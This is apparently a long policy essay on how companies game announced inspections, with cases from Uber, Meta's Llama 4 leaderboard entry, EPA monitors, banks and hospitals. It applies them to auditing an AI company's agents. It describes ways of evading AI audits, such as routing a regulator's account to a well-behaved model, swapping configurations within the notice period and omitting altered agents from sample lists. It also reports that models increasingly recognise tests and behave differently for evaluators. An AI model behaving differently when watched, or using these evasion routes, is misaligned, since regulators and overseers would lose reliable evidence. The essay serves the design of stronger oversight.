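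The New York Times exposed Uber's Greyball tool in March 2017, using documents and interviews with current and former employees. Uber first defended it as protection against people who violated its terms of service, including competitors and officials running stings. Days later, its security chief, Joe Sullivan, barred staff from using it against local regulators but said the ban would take some time to implement fully, according to DW's *Uber bans secret deception tool* (2017). Portland later investigated and found that Uber had tagged 16 officials there and refused at least 29 of their ride requests.

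Portland's checks were unannounced, and they failed because the inspectors were not anonymous. Uber's servers answered each account separately, so the company could deceive 16 people without changing the service for anyone else. An AI provider also answers each account separately. If a regulator tests the provider with 10,000 agents from an account in the regulator's own name, the provider can send those requests to a well-behaved model and handle all other requests as usual.

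### The searches that Meta ran first

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes the Ad Library, a searchable database of the ads it carries. In 2024 Japanese regulators were using the Ad Library to see how many scam ads were getting through. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Carrier Management (2025) republished a Reuters investigation, based on internal Meta documents, into the company's response.

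Meta staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users searched for in the ad library to find scams. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. In one memo, they reported fewer than 100 such ads in the last week of the effort and none in its final four days. A prominent legislator told the press that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule Meta feared. Whether the cleaner search results persuaded the government is unknown, and the responsible ministry would not comment. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, which one document described as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

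Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that there was nothing misleading about this, because ads deleted from the library also disappear from Meta's platforms. He has a point, since the ads that Meta deleted in Japan were gone for everyone, whereas Volkswagen's cars polluted as soon as they left the laboratory. Stone's other argument, that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform, is much weaker. If there are 10,000 scam ads and the regulators' usual searches find 100 of them, deleting those 100 would bring the regulators' count to zero but reduce the true count by only 1 percent. The regulators were relying on their searches as a sample, and once Meta knew what was in it, they could no longer use it to judge the rest.

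Meta had a financial reason to prefer the cheaper fix to verifying all advertisers, which it estimated would cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8 percent of its revenue. In its tests in markets that required verification, such as Taiwan, scam ads immediately fell by as much as 29 percent, although many of the blocked ads then ran in other countries. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the Japanese case to argue for audits that hide their questions from the auditee.

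### Llama 4 on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a language model whose weights anyone could download. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that Meta's launch text advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". LMArena, since renamed Arena, is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. AI companies advertise their places on its leaderboard, though it is not a safety audit.

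The experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena's leaderboard. People who used the released model elsewhere found it noticeably different, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons people had voted on, in which the experimental model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. When LMArena tested the standard version, it came 32nd. The drop of 30 places overstates the difference in quality, since many models had nearly equal scores, but a buyer who chose Maverick for its second place would have received a different version from the one ranked.

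Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes, despite its title, that LMArena did not expressly forbid customized versions and that Meta's entry had "Experimental" in its name. But readers could not tell from the entry that the result did not apply to the model they could download. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said that users were reporting uneven quality because services were still setting the model up. He also denied that Meta had trained on test questions, but neither answer explains why Meta entered a different model from the one it released.

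In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and criticized much of Meta's AI division harshly, so he was not a neutral source, but his account fits what outsiders had already seen. Meta disclosed the substitution in small print and advertised the rank that came from it. That is misleading, but far less serious than building software to hide from a regulator.

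LMArena tightened its rules in steps, as it had promised. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, did not require a model tested before release to match the released one. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in September 2025 the site began marking a score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing before the model's release. The mark stays until enough people have voted on the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, requires companies that want a score published at launch to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if it finds a difference.

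The written promise comes from the party with the most to gain by breaking it. The fresh votes are better evidence, although a provider that recognized Arena's account could still treat its requests differently, as Uber did with the officials' requests. "Identical" also did not cover the whole configuration, because the April 2026 policy let providers choose a system prompt for testing a released model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, drops that permission.

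Companies may still test several variants in private before they release one. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* defends the practice by arguing that every provider has the same access. The practice inflates the scores of companies that test many variants, but it isn't substitution as long as they release the variant that earned the score.

### Early snapshots and unfinished models

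Smaller mismatches between the tested and the released model are common enough that companies mention them in passing. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", a copy of the model saved during training. It also states that xAI added a fixed safety prompt and input filters when it offered the model to developers, so the checkpoint was only part of what developers would use.

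For a later model, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports results on the final version unless otherwise stated, but outside evaluators received an early snapshot to test refusals. The evaluators with the least reason to flatter the model therefore worked on a version further from the one the public got. OpenAI had a similar problem before Llama 4. Zvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* quotes an OpenAI employee who conceded in December 2024 that some published o1 results did not come from the release version, which the employee expected to be better.

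These three differences look like the result of haste, and none of the disclosures is evidence of an intent to deceive. Training often continues until shortly before a launch, and thorough testing takes time, so a company in a hurry tests the version it has. The companies or their staff disclosed the differences, and an unfinished model may do worse on a test as easily as better. It also behaves the same way for everyone who is given it, whereas Volkswagen and Uber made their software behave differently when it appeared to be under inspection.

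An evaluator who has tested only an earlier version of a model can't say much about the released one, because further training can weaken refusals, intentionally or not. A company that tested too early because it was rushed can repeat the important tests on the final version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic ran its final rounds of safety evaluations on the version it released, so this is feasible even under commercial pressure. A regulator has more reason to suspect a company that refuses to repeat the tests, or to let outsiders repeat them, than one that was merely late.

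Language models now sometimes recognize when they are being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that this had become more common. A model may therefore behave differently for its evaluators even if management never ordered it.

### How the differences came out

Outsiders could gather their own evidence about ordinary use in the Volkswagen and Llama 4 cases because the products were already public. Anyone could borrow a Jetta or download Maverick. Volkswagen's deception came out after researchers drove the cars as owners would and took their own readings. The Llama 4 case was mostly similar. Users compared the released model with the one on the leaderboard, although Meta had itself named the experimental version in its announcement. Statistical tests can now detect model substitution better than users can by eye.

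Greyball and the Ad Library fit this pattern less well. A rider in Portland saw a normal app and had no reason to compare it with an inspector's. A Facebook user in Japan might have seen a scam ad but couldn't know that Meta was rehearsing the regulators' searches. Employees and internal documents exposed both companies, and the evidence was more about what managers had done than what users got. More broadly, in all four cases somebody obtained evidence other than what the company had prepared for its inspectors.

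Leaks and outside measurements may be slow to expose a deception. Outsiders spotted the Llama 4 difference within days, but Greyball worked for more than two years, and Volkswagen sold its diesels for about seven years before it confessed. A deception that no employee leaked and no outsider measured would be missing from the record, so nobody can tell from the known cases how often these methods succeed.

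The company with 10,000 agents would be easiest to catch where its agents deal with the public, because customers could keep their conversations and a regulator could pose as a customer. The 300 agents that move money have no outside users, and if the company hosts them itself, nobody else can get a copy to compare. Banks and suppliers would see some of the payments but none of the refusals. An engineer could still speak out, as Uber's employees did, though only a handful might know about the swap.

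## Do announced audits miss what surprise visits find?

Leaks and outside measurements expose individual companies but show little about how common gaming is. Researchers can estimate its prevalence when they have a second record covering times when no inspector was present, or when inspectors visit some places with warning and others without. They have done so for air pollution, banks, hospitals and food plants. Some studies found large effects, but the most rigorous trial of surprise visits found none. Whether unannounced checks are worth the effort depends on why these results differ.

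### Pollution on the days nobody measures

The EPA uses ground monitors to decide whether American counties meet national limits on particle pollution. Many of these monitors collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch, so the EPA saves money by letting some of them run only one day in six. For years it published the calendar of monitored days in advance.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, compared air pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near 1,193 of these sites, in 563 counties, between 2001 and 2013. A NASA satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitors were running, and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. It was similar across the five unmonitored days in each cycle and fell only on the sixth, when the monitors ran. Weather and traffic do not follow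 a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation.

Zou also found no gap where nobody had a reason to game the calendar. The air was no cleaner on the calendar's dates near monitors that ran every day, or near some 800 monitors that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. In 490 cases the authorities retired a one-in-six-day site, and the gap there of about 2.1 percent closed because pollution rose on the days that used to be monitored. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days, not just moving them to the next day.

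The average gap was small, about the size of the difference between weekdays and weekends. But it exceeded 7 percent when a county's readings for the previous month were above the annual limit, and it disappeared when they were far below. Counties that break the limits face stricter factory permits and can lose federal highway money, so the gap was widest where a bad reading would have had the worst consequences.

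It is less clear who was responsible. Factories rarely see last month's readings, but local governments do. Zou examined 6,232 warnings in which local agencies alerted the public to bad air and asked people to drive less and save energy. Agencies were about 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That accounts for only about 100 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers were also more likely to have large gaps. These factories often run below capacity, which may make it easier for them to slow down for a day.

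In its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), the EPA Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, estimated that between 2014 and 2020 pollution was about 9 percent higher on days when monitors on a one-in-three-day schedule were off. It found worse air on unmonitored days at 151 of 423 sites with part-time schedules. The Inspector General cautioned that none of this shows malicious behavior at any specific site. The EPA's air office replied that its own analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses.

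The two studies agree that air is worse when monitors are off, but they disagree about where. Zou found almost no gap at one-in-three-day sites, where the Inspector General found 9 percent. The Inspector General's analysis of one-in-six-day sites, where Zou found the effect, was inconclusive. The Inspector General also found a gap of about 4 percent at sites that are supposed to run daily. A published calendar cannot explain that gap, but agencies switching monitors off on bad days could. The studies also cover different periods and measure pollution differently. Zou used only satellite readings, whereas the Inspector General used a model that combines them with weather data and readings from the ground monitors. Such a model has more data when a monitor is running, which may create part of the gap. Zou's smaller estimate is more convincing because the gap disappeared wherever the incentive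 to game the monitoring was absent.

In December 2024, after the Inspector General's staff raised the issue, the EPA agreed to stop publishing the schedule. This is a modest remedy because state and local agencies, which issue the warnings Zou studied, still receive the schedule so they can run the monitors. The cycle is also regular, so anyone who learns one monitored date can work out the rest. The EPA could choose dates at random, but it chose a fixed cycle to limit the cost of sending out technicians.

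Keeping audit dates secret also does little if the auditee can watch the readings. The Inspector General describes a company that in 2017 received near real-time data from Texas regulators, at five-minute intervals, and allegedly adjusted its emissions to keep a nearby monitor's readings down. Oklahoma gave the company similar access but withdrew it after hearing such an allegation.

### Banks on the last day of the quarter

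Banks have a similar incentive when a rule depends on their balance sheet on a single day. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures, and regulators set a minimum to keep banks from borrowing too much. Many European banks have reported the ratio as of the last day of the quarter, while American banks have used an average of their daily assets over the quarter.

A bank can shrink quickly by cutting back its repos, which are short-term, often overnight, loans secured by bonds. The economist Benjamin Munyan examined daily data from a large part of the American repo market in a 2015 working paper for the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. Non-US banks withdrew an average of $170 billion from this market at the end of every quarter, about a tenth of its size, and came back soon afterward. American banks had little to gain from this because they were measured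 on an average over about 90 days, which a single day of lower borrowing barely changes.

The largest American banks face a separate capital surcharge that has relied partly on year-end figures, and Federal Reserve economists have found that these banks, too, trim some of their exposures in the fourth quarter. In 2018 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, called this kind of window dressing unacceptable. The next year it required large international banks to disclose daily averages for their repos and similar trades alongside the quarter-end figure.

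The banks' quarter-end balance sheets were accurate for the day they described, much like Enron's after its temporary sales at the end of 1999. A surprise inspection could have caught a bank on an ordinary day, but averaging was simpler. It was possible because banks already record their positions every day, and it removed the reward for looking good on one date. An inspector who can observe on only a few days has no such average and has to rely on surprise.

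### A trial that found no difference

Hospitals in more than 70 countries undergo accreditation, in which outside surveyors check them against standards. The hospital usually knows the date six to 12 months ahead, and critics complain that it uses the time to make itself look better than it usually is. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, tested this complaint by randomly assigning 12 public hospitals in Denmark to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones. All 23 hospitals received a date for a meeting with the surveyors, and the researchers let them assume that the survey would take place two days before that meeting. At the 12 hospitals in the unannounced group, the surveyors arrived about three months early.

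The surveyors checked 113 indicators and made 16,202 usable assessments. They found full compliance in 96.0 percent of assessments at hospitals surveyed without notice and 96.5 percent at those given notice. The estimated difference of 0.6 percentage points was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on the standards most critical to patient safety. The researchers concluded that unannounced surveys were no better at finding problems.

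This result rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one. In planning the study, the researchers assumed that surprise would double the share of failed assessments, from 5 to 10 percent, and it clearly did not. But their confidence interval extends to an increase of 2.5 percentage points. The forewarned hospitals failed about 3.5 percent of assessments, so the true rate for surprised hospitals could be as high as 6 percent, which is about 70 percent more failures.

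The trial also gave hospitals that knew the date no formal incentive to prepare, because the researchers had agreed that the results would stay unpublished and would not affect accreditation. Danish doctors were already complaining that accreditation took time away from patients, and Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers may have chosen to do nothing, though they found no evidence of an agreement to do so. The trial is good evidence about hospitals with little at stake, but only weak evidence about a company that would lose its license or its listing if it failed.

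Dutch researchers reached a similar result in nursing homes. In *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*, Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) found only three relevant articles in the literature. They then had inspectors visit homes unannounced and return later by appointment. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks, or different ones, but they gave inspectors a better view of residents' care. Announced visits were better for judging how the home was organized. Because the unannounced visit came first, inspectors may already have known what to look for when they returned.

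*Short-Notice and Unannounced Survey Methods* (Hinchcliff, Glennie and colleagues, 2017), a review for Australia's healthcare safety commission, describes a 2009 trial in which accreditation agencies gave 20 healthcare organizations and seven general practices two days' notice, instead of the usual four months for hospitals and a year for general practices. Ratings were broadly similar to those from each organization's previous survey, but more organizations fell below the pass mark, largely because they did worse on clinical care. Their results on administrative standards barely changed. The trial was small and not randomized, so it is weak evidence by itself. Australia ran another trial in 2017 and then made short-notice assessment compulsory for all hospitals, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, a protocol for a study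 of the policy's effects.

### What a food plant can fix in a day

The difference was much bigger in Finnish food inspections. Kosola, Kiviniemi and Lundén (2022), in *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*, used records from meat, fish and dairy plants from 2016 to 2019 to compare announced and unannounced routine inspections of plants that had earned a good grade the time before. Inspectors found faults that endangered food safety or misled consumers on 16.4 percent of 828 unannounced visits, 2.4 times the rate of 6.7 percent on 2,929 announced ones.

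Nobody assigned these visits at random, and inspectors may have chosen to surprise the plants they had doubts about. Kosola and colleagues also could not test the difference statistically, because the records included repeated visits to the same plants. But a general suspicion about certain plants would not easily explain why the size of the gap depended so much on what the inspectors were checking:

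| What inspectors checked | How many times as common serious faults were on unannounced visits |
|---|---|
| Display of the last inspection report | 11.7 |
| Hygiene in food storage | 9.2 |
| Staff working clothes | 7.8 |
| Separation of clean and less clean work | 6.1 |
| Maintenance of the building | 3.1 |
| The plant's own sampling and tests | 2.2 |

A manager who expects an inspector tomorrow can hand out clean coats and post the missing report. Staff can keep clean and dirty work separate for a day, then return to their old habits. Replacing a damaged floor takes longer, and a plant cannot make up months of skipped laboratory tests overnight. Even these slower-to-fix problems were worse on surprise visits, though that may reflect which plants the inspectors chose. Dairy plants, which had few serious faults to hide, earned the top grade about as often on announced visits as on surprise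 ones.

A 2017 study of food service establishments, cited by Kosola and colleagues, varied the amount of notice given before inspections. A day's warning affected the grades, while an hour's warning let managers get organized for the visit but did not leave enough time to correct violations. A typical kitchen therefore needs somewhere between an hour and a day to correct them.

A 1996 American study compared unannounced inspections of a random sample of childcare centers with announced inspections from the previous six months. According to Hinchcliff and colleagues, centers that had done well in the announced inspections did equally well when surprised, while those that had done badly did even worse. The weak centers had been hiding some of their problems when they had notice, though evidently not all of them.

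These results can be reconciled because surprise matters mainly when the auditee has a reason to change what the inspector will see and can do so within the notice period. Staff can put on clean coats in that time, but damaged floors take longer to repair. The Danish hospitals had plenty of notice but no formal reason to use it. The Dutch homes may have had risks that they could not remove in the time available, which would explain why announcing visits did not hide them. In the Australian trial, the clinical standards concerned what staff did every day, which they could improve for a while with months of warning. The administrative standards mostly concerned arrangements that were in place whether or not a visit was announced.

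### After the inspectors arrive

Auditees can't prepare for the specific date of an unannounced visit, but they know they are being inspected once it begins. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, surveys them without warning every 18 to 36 months. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during survey weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using data from 2008 to 2012. Of the 244,787 patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the other weeks.

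Barnett and colleagues estimated that the reduction was 0.12 percentage points after adjusting for differences between patients, which would mean roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in survey weeks. At major teaching hospitals, the reduction was 0.38 percentage points. They picked survey dates at random 1,000 times, and the real dates showed a larger drop than 99.5 percent of the random ones, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

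It is unclear how the hospitals improved. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article, that rates of infection and other safety measures that surveyors focus on did not change significantly, and that the improvement faded soon after the surveyors left. The researchers suspect that doctors and nurses paid closer attention while they were being watched. AcademyHealth, a health research organization, notes in a commentary that the effect is small, that the study covers only Medicare patients, and that an observational study cannot prove the cause. The study also can't show whether surprise made any difference, because it had no announced surveys for comparison.

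Hospitals save more lives during an inspection, so even on a surprise visit, an auditor may see an organization performing better than usual. People can become more careful within minutes of an inspector's arrival, even without advance notice.

Some organizations use the time between an inspector's arrival and the inspection to correct or hide violations. On April 5, 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal law lets mine inspectors arrive without warning and makes it a crime to warn a mine that they are coming. Investigators from the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator, found that the mine's operator, a subsidiary of Massey Energy, had routinely warned its crews of inspections. Guards at the gate radioed the office when an inspector arrived, and staff there phoned the warning underground. The inspector had to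 travel a long way to reach the miners, which gave crews time to improve the ventilation, cover explosive coal dust with crushed limestone, or stop working.

A jury later convicted the mine's security chief of lying to investigators about the warnings and of trying to have security records destroyed. A superintendent pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included the warnings. Inspections at Upper Big Branch were officially unannounced, but the warnings gave the mine as much notice as it took inspectors to travel from the gate to the coal. Hinchcliff and colleagues list tip-offs as a general weakness of unannounced surveys. They also note a concern about corruption, which is most serious where a bad result could close the organization, because advance warning is most valuable there.

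### Drug factories abroad

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually inspects domestic factories without warning but has generally given foreign ones advance notice. More than half of the factories that make drugs for the American market are abroad, many of them in India and China. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by Congress's audit office, adds that inspectors abroad may rely on the factory for translation. A company that provides the interpreter has some control over what the inspector learns, even during a surprise visit.

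The FDA began a pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and evaluated the first phase in April 2023. GAO confirmed that the evaluation followed good practice for a pilot, but GAO's published update does not give the results. The FDA had made further progress with the pilot by May 2024, according to GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024). However, it was struggling to keep its investigators, who were leaving partly because of the travel, and a shortage of investigators limits the usefulness of a surprise-visit program. The FDA inspected 36 percent fewer drug factories in the 2023 financial year than in 2019.

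In May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories, building on its pilots in India and China. FDA (2025) argued that foreign companies often had weeks to prepare, and that inspectors still found serious deficiencies more than twice as often as in the United States. This suggests that companies could not hide everything even with weeks of notice, but it does not show how much they did hide, because foreign and American factories may differ in many other ways. To measure that, the agency would have to compare similar foreign factories inspected with and without warning, which it does not do in the announcement.

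The agency also said it would clarify its rules so that investigators refuse hotels, taxis and other travel arrangements from the companies they inspect. This may matter as much as the change in notice, because a company that sends a car to the airport knows when the inspector has landed.

### Two hours at an enrichment plant

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with the same problem by basing the notice they give on how long cheating would take. A uranium enrichment plant spins gas through long chains of centrifuges called cascades. These machines make fuel for power stations, but they can also make material for weapons if the operator changes how they are connected and run. Operators do not want inspectors moving freely around the cascade halls, because the centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help other states build a bomb.

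In the early 1980s the countries with this technology negotiated a compromise with the IAEA called limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to see the cascade halls without notice, and the operator must let them in within two hours. The arrangement limits these visits to between four and 12 a year at a typical plant of the period. Two hours is enough time to cover sensitive equipment, but not to reconnect the cascades and remove the evidence that they made anything else.

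The IAEA also uses short notice under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many states have signed to give inspectors wider access. Inspectors usually give 24 hours' notice before visiting a location, but only two hours or less if they are already on the site and ask to see another building there. At some plants that make nuclear fuel, the operator enters records of its material into a secure electronic mailbox before it knows whether an inspection will follow. Inspectors then arrive at short notice and compare the material with those records, which the operator can no longer change.

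These arrangements work because physical changes at a nuclear plant are slow and leave traces. Inspectors can give some notice, as long as it is shorter than the time a convincing cover-up would take.

### How quickly an AI company can change

Software is among the cases where advance notice matters most. If the company with 10,000 agents can swap in its approved configuration in ten seconds, even the two hours' notice allowed at an enrichment plant would be 720 times as long as it needs. An announced audit of what the agents are running therefore provides almost no evidence of what they ran the day before.

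A surprise visit is only slightly better than an announced one if the inspectors have to sign in at reception. The company can switch configurations while they wait for their badges, just as the miners at Upper Big Branch tidied up while the inspector traveled toward them. Remote checks from the regulator's own account could fail as Portland's did with Uber. To catch a prepared swap, the auditor has to obtain evidence that the company produced before it knew of the check, or send requests that look like ordinary work. The nuclear industry's mailbox suggests one way to get the earlier evidence. The company could file a record of its running configurations with an outside party every hour, before anyone chose which hours to examine. It could still file false records, but it would have to commit to them without knowing which ones an auditor would test.

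A company can switch systems in ten seconds only if both already exist. One that never built the approved configuration, or never tested its agents with the safeguards on, might need days or weeks to get it working. Rewriting a year of logs to agree with bank payments, customer emails and the model provider's bills would also take time. Surprise visits are useful against this slower preparation, even when the inspectors have to wait at reception. The live configuration is like the clean coats in the Finnish food plants, which could be changed quickly, while the year's records are closer to the damaged floor, which took longer to fix.

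### What scheduled audits are good for

Announcing an inspection helps when the evidence takes time to assemble. In Norway, health inspectors write to an organization about eight weeks before they visit, according to *Inspecting teams' and organisations' expectations regarding external inspections in health care*. They ask for its written procedures and an account of who is responsible for what, and use these to plan the visit. On site they interview managers and clinical staff, and examine complaints, internal audits and patient records. If they came unannounced, some of the people they need to interview might be in surgery or on holiday. Even the FDA announces some of its domestic inspections, to make sure that the right records and staff are available.

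Hinchcliff and colleagues conclude that scheduled surveys remain indispensable for standards of this kind, and that unannounced ones should complement them. As a compromise, the Dutch health inspectorate generally arrives unannounced but says beforehand which theme it will inspect in the coming months, according to *Publication of inspection frameworks*, a study of Dutch healthcare regulation. Every provider then has a reason to improve on that theme without knowing the date, but also knows which other themes it can neglect in the meantime.

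Several parts of an audit of an AI workforce depend little on surprise. In a scheduled audit, auditors could establish who is allowed to change a system prompt or turn off a filter, who must approve the change, and whether anyone reviews it afterward. They could read a year of change records and incident reports, interview the engineers who maintain the routing, and examine the company's contract with its model provider. They could also test the approved configuration at length, which is the best way to find out whether its safeguards work.

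Deep reviews of records can also miss problems, because the auditee usually writes the records. Wirecard's auditors had ample notice and plenty of documents but missed the fraud for years. At the Upper Big Branch mine, investigators found that the operator had recorded some hazards in an internal log but left them out of the official book that inspectors read. A scheduled audit is therefore most useful when it gives auditors time to compare the company's records with someone else's, such as the bank's or the model provider's.

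Hinchcliff and colleagues suggest using surprise visits to follow up on the standards that an organization failed in a scheduled survey. This would use inspectors efficiently, and the childcare study supports concentrating on weak performers. But it would miss an AI company that switched to its approved configuration just for the scheduled audit, because that company would have passed, so some surprise checks have to go to organizations with excellent results.

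## How many checks are enough, and how much warning is too much?

The number of surprise checks a regulator needs depends on how much of the time the company cheats and how sure the regulator wants to be of catching it. But no number of checks is enough if the company can finish switching systems before anyone looks.

### Catching a part-time cheat

Suppose a company runs a forbidden configuration for a fraction f of the time, and an auditor looks at one random moment. The auditor finds the forbidden configuration with probability f and misses it with probability 1 − f. With n checks at independent random moments, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − f)^n, so the chance of catching it at least once is

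1 − (1 − f)^n

A company that cheats a fifth of the time (f = 0.2) has an 80 percent chance of escaping any single check. Its chance of escaping 12 checks is 0.8^12, or about 7 percent, so the auditor catches it about 93 percent of the time. If the company cheats only 5 percent of the time (f = 0.05), or about 18 days a year, the auditor catches it with 12 checks only about 46 percent of the time and would need 59 checks to reach 95 percent. As a rule of thumb, a 95 percent chance of catching a company takes about 3/f checks.

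The formula also applies to samples of things other than moments. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that auditors pick pieces of an AI company's research and question the responsible staff, who must show without AI help that they understand the work. They argue that a sample can reveal systematic failures at modest cost. The formula supports this if failures are common. If staff would fail on a quarter of the pieces, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure, but the chance drops to 16 percent if staff would fail on one piece in 100.

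An auditor can also inspect a violation and fail to recognize it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects eight of a company's 20 controls and recognizes a faulty one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is 8/20 × 0.8, or 32 percent, in one audit and about 69 percent over three annual audits. The paper recommends better detection over more auditors. Raising either by the same proportion has the same effect in the formula, so the advice depends on automated checks being cheap. The 69 percent figure also assumes that each audit has an independent chance of catching the fault. If the auditors' test cannot recognize a certain fault, they will miss it every year.

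False alarms also add up over repeated checks. An honest company with a 5 percent chance of failing any one check by accident has a 46 percent chance of failing at least one of 12. An auditor has the same chance of catching a company that cheats 5 percent of the time, so one failed check in a year justifies an investigation but doesn't prove cheating.

### Sampling 10,000 agents

Now suppose the company with 10,000 agents has altered 1 percent of them, or 100. An auditor who tests 300 agents at random will find at least one altered agent about 95 percent of the time, because the chance of missing them all is about 0.99^300, or 5 percent. The size of the workforce hardly matters, since a sample of 300 would do almost as well against a million agents if the company had altered 1 percent of them.

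Random samples are bad at finding a few dangerous agents, though. If the company has altered only ten of the 300 agents that move money, a random sample of 300 from the whole workforce has about a 26 percent chance of including at least one of them. With the same number of tests, the auditor could examine every agent that moves money. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) reports a similar result from arms control: inspectors should put more effort where violations are more profitable, and violators will concentrate there too.

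The 95 percent figure also assumes that the auditor draws the sample from a complete list. If the company picks the 300 agents, it can pick 300 unaltered ones. If the company supplies a list that omits half of the altered agents, the auditor's chance of finding one falls to about 78 percent. If the list omits all of them, the chance is zero whatever the sample size.

Samples of time can fail in the same ways. A company that cheats a fifth of the time, but only at night, won't be caught by 12 checks in office hours. Twelve checks in the same week also don't count as 12 independent ones. If the company does all its cheating in a single ten-week stretch, those checks will nearly always either all catch it or all miss it, and the chance of catching it is only about one in five.

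### Notice against switching time

The formula holds only if the notice period is shorter than the switching time. Otherwise each check has no chance of finding the forbidden configuration, and 1 − (1 − 0)^n is zero for any n. For example, 12,000 checks with a minute's notice would never catch a company that can switch in ten seconds.

The cutoff may be less sharp in practice, because swaps can go wrong. Suppose a company cheats a fifth of the time and botches one swap in 20. Each check then has a 1 percent chance (0.2 × 0.05) of catching it. Twelve checks would catch the company about 11 percent of the time, and the auditor would need 299 checks for a 95 percent chance of catching it.

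Switching a whole workforce may also take longer than switching one agent. If the company has to restart its 10,000 agents in batches of 1,000, at ten minutes a batch, it needs 100 minutes. An auditor who gives an hour's notice will find 4,000 agents still in the forbidden configuration, and ten random tests would almost certainly include at least one of them. A company that keeps a compliant set of agents on standby avoids this delay by redirecting all its requests to them at once.

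How much warning is too much depends on how quickly the organization could alter the evidence. Ten seconds may be too much for a live configuration, while a week does little harm if the logs would take two weeks to rewrite.

The formula also applies to hourly records that the company files before the auditor picks which ones to examine, like those in the nuclear industry's mailbox. If 5 percent of a year's 8,760 hourly records are false, a random sample of 59 will include at least one false record about 95 percent of the time, though the auditor still has to recognize it as false.

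### Making cheating a bad bet

A regulator that wants to prevent cheating may not need a 95 percent chance of catching it. A company loses money on average by cheating when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeds the gain. If a forbidden configuration saves the company $10 million a year and the penalty is $50 million, any chance of detection above 20 percent is enough, so the 46 percent from 12 checks would do. If the company also loses the $10 million when caught, the threshold falls to the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, or about 17 percent. Avenhaus derives this version for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty.

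Deterring a company that gains a lot from cheating takes a very large penalty. Meta estimated that verifying all its advertisers would cost about $2 billion, plus some lost revenue. If the chance of detection were one in ten, a regulator would have to threaten a penalty of more than $20 billion, about seven times Volkswagen's criminal penalty, to deter a company from dodging a duty that expensive. At some point, improving the chance of detection is easier than raising the penalty.

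Under the formula, a rare severe penalty deters as well as a frequent mild one if probability times penalty is the same. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this by randomly auditing the outputs of language models in training and penalizing those that failed. The researchers audited 2, 5 or 20 percent of outputs and set the penalty at 50, 20 or 5 respectively, so the product was always 1. A judge then compared the resulting models' answers with others. Models trained with the rarest, most severe audits won 67.2 percent of comparisons, barely more than the 66.6 percent for models trained without audits. The win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency.

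The experiment is weak evidence about companies. Each setting had only three training runs, and a model in training learns from penalties it has received, whereas a company's lawyers can read about a fine in advance. Managers who have never met anyone who was fined might still behave rather like the models.

### Inspectors have incentives too

So far, the auditor has checked at a fixed rate regardless of what the company does. Inspection games instead treat the inspector and the inspected party as two players who respond to each other. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) trace the field to arms control studies in the 1960s. They present inspection as an extension of ordinary statistical testing in which the inspected party may manipulate the data to hide what it has done.

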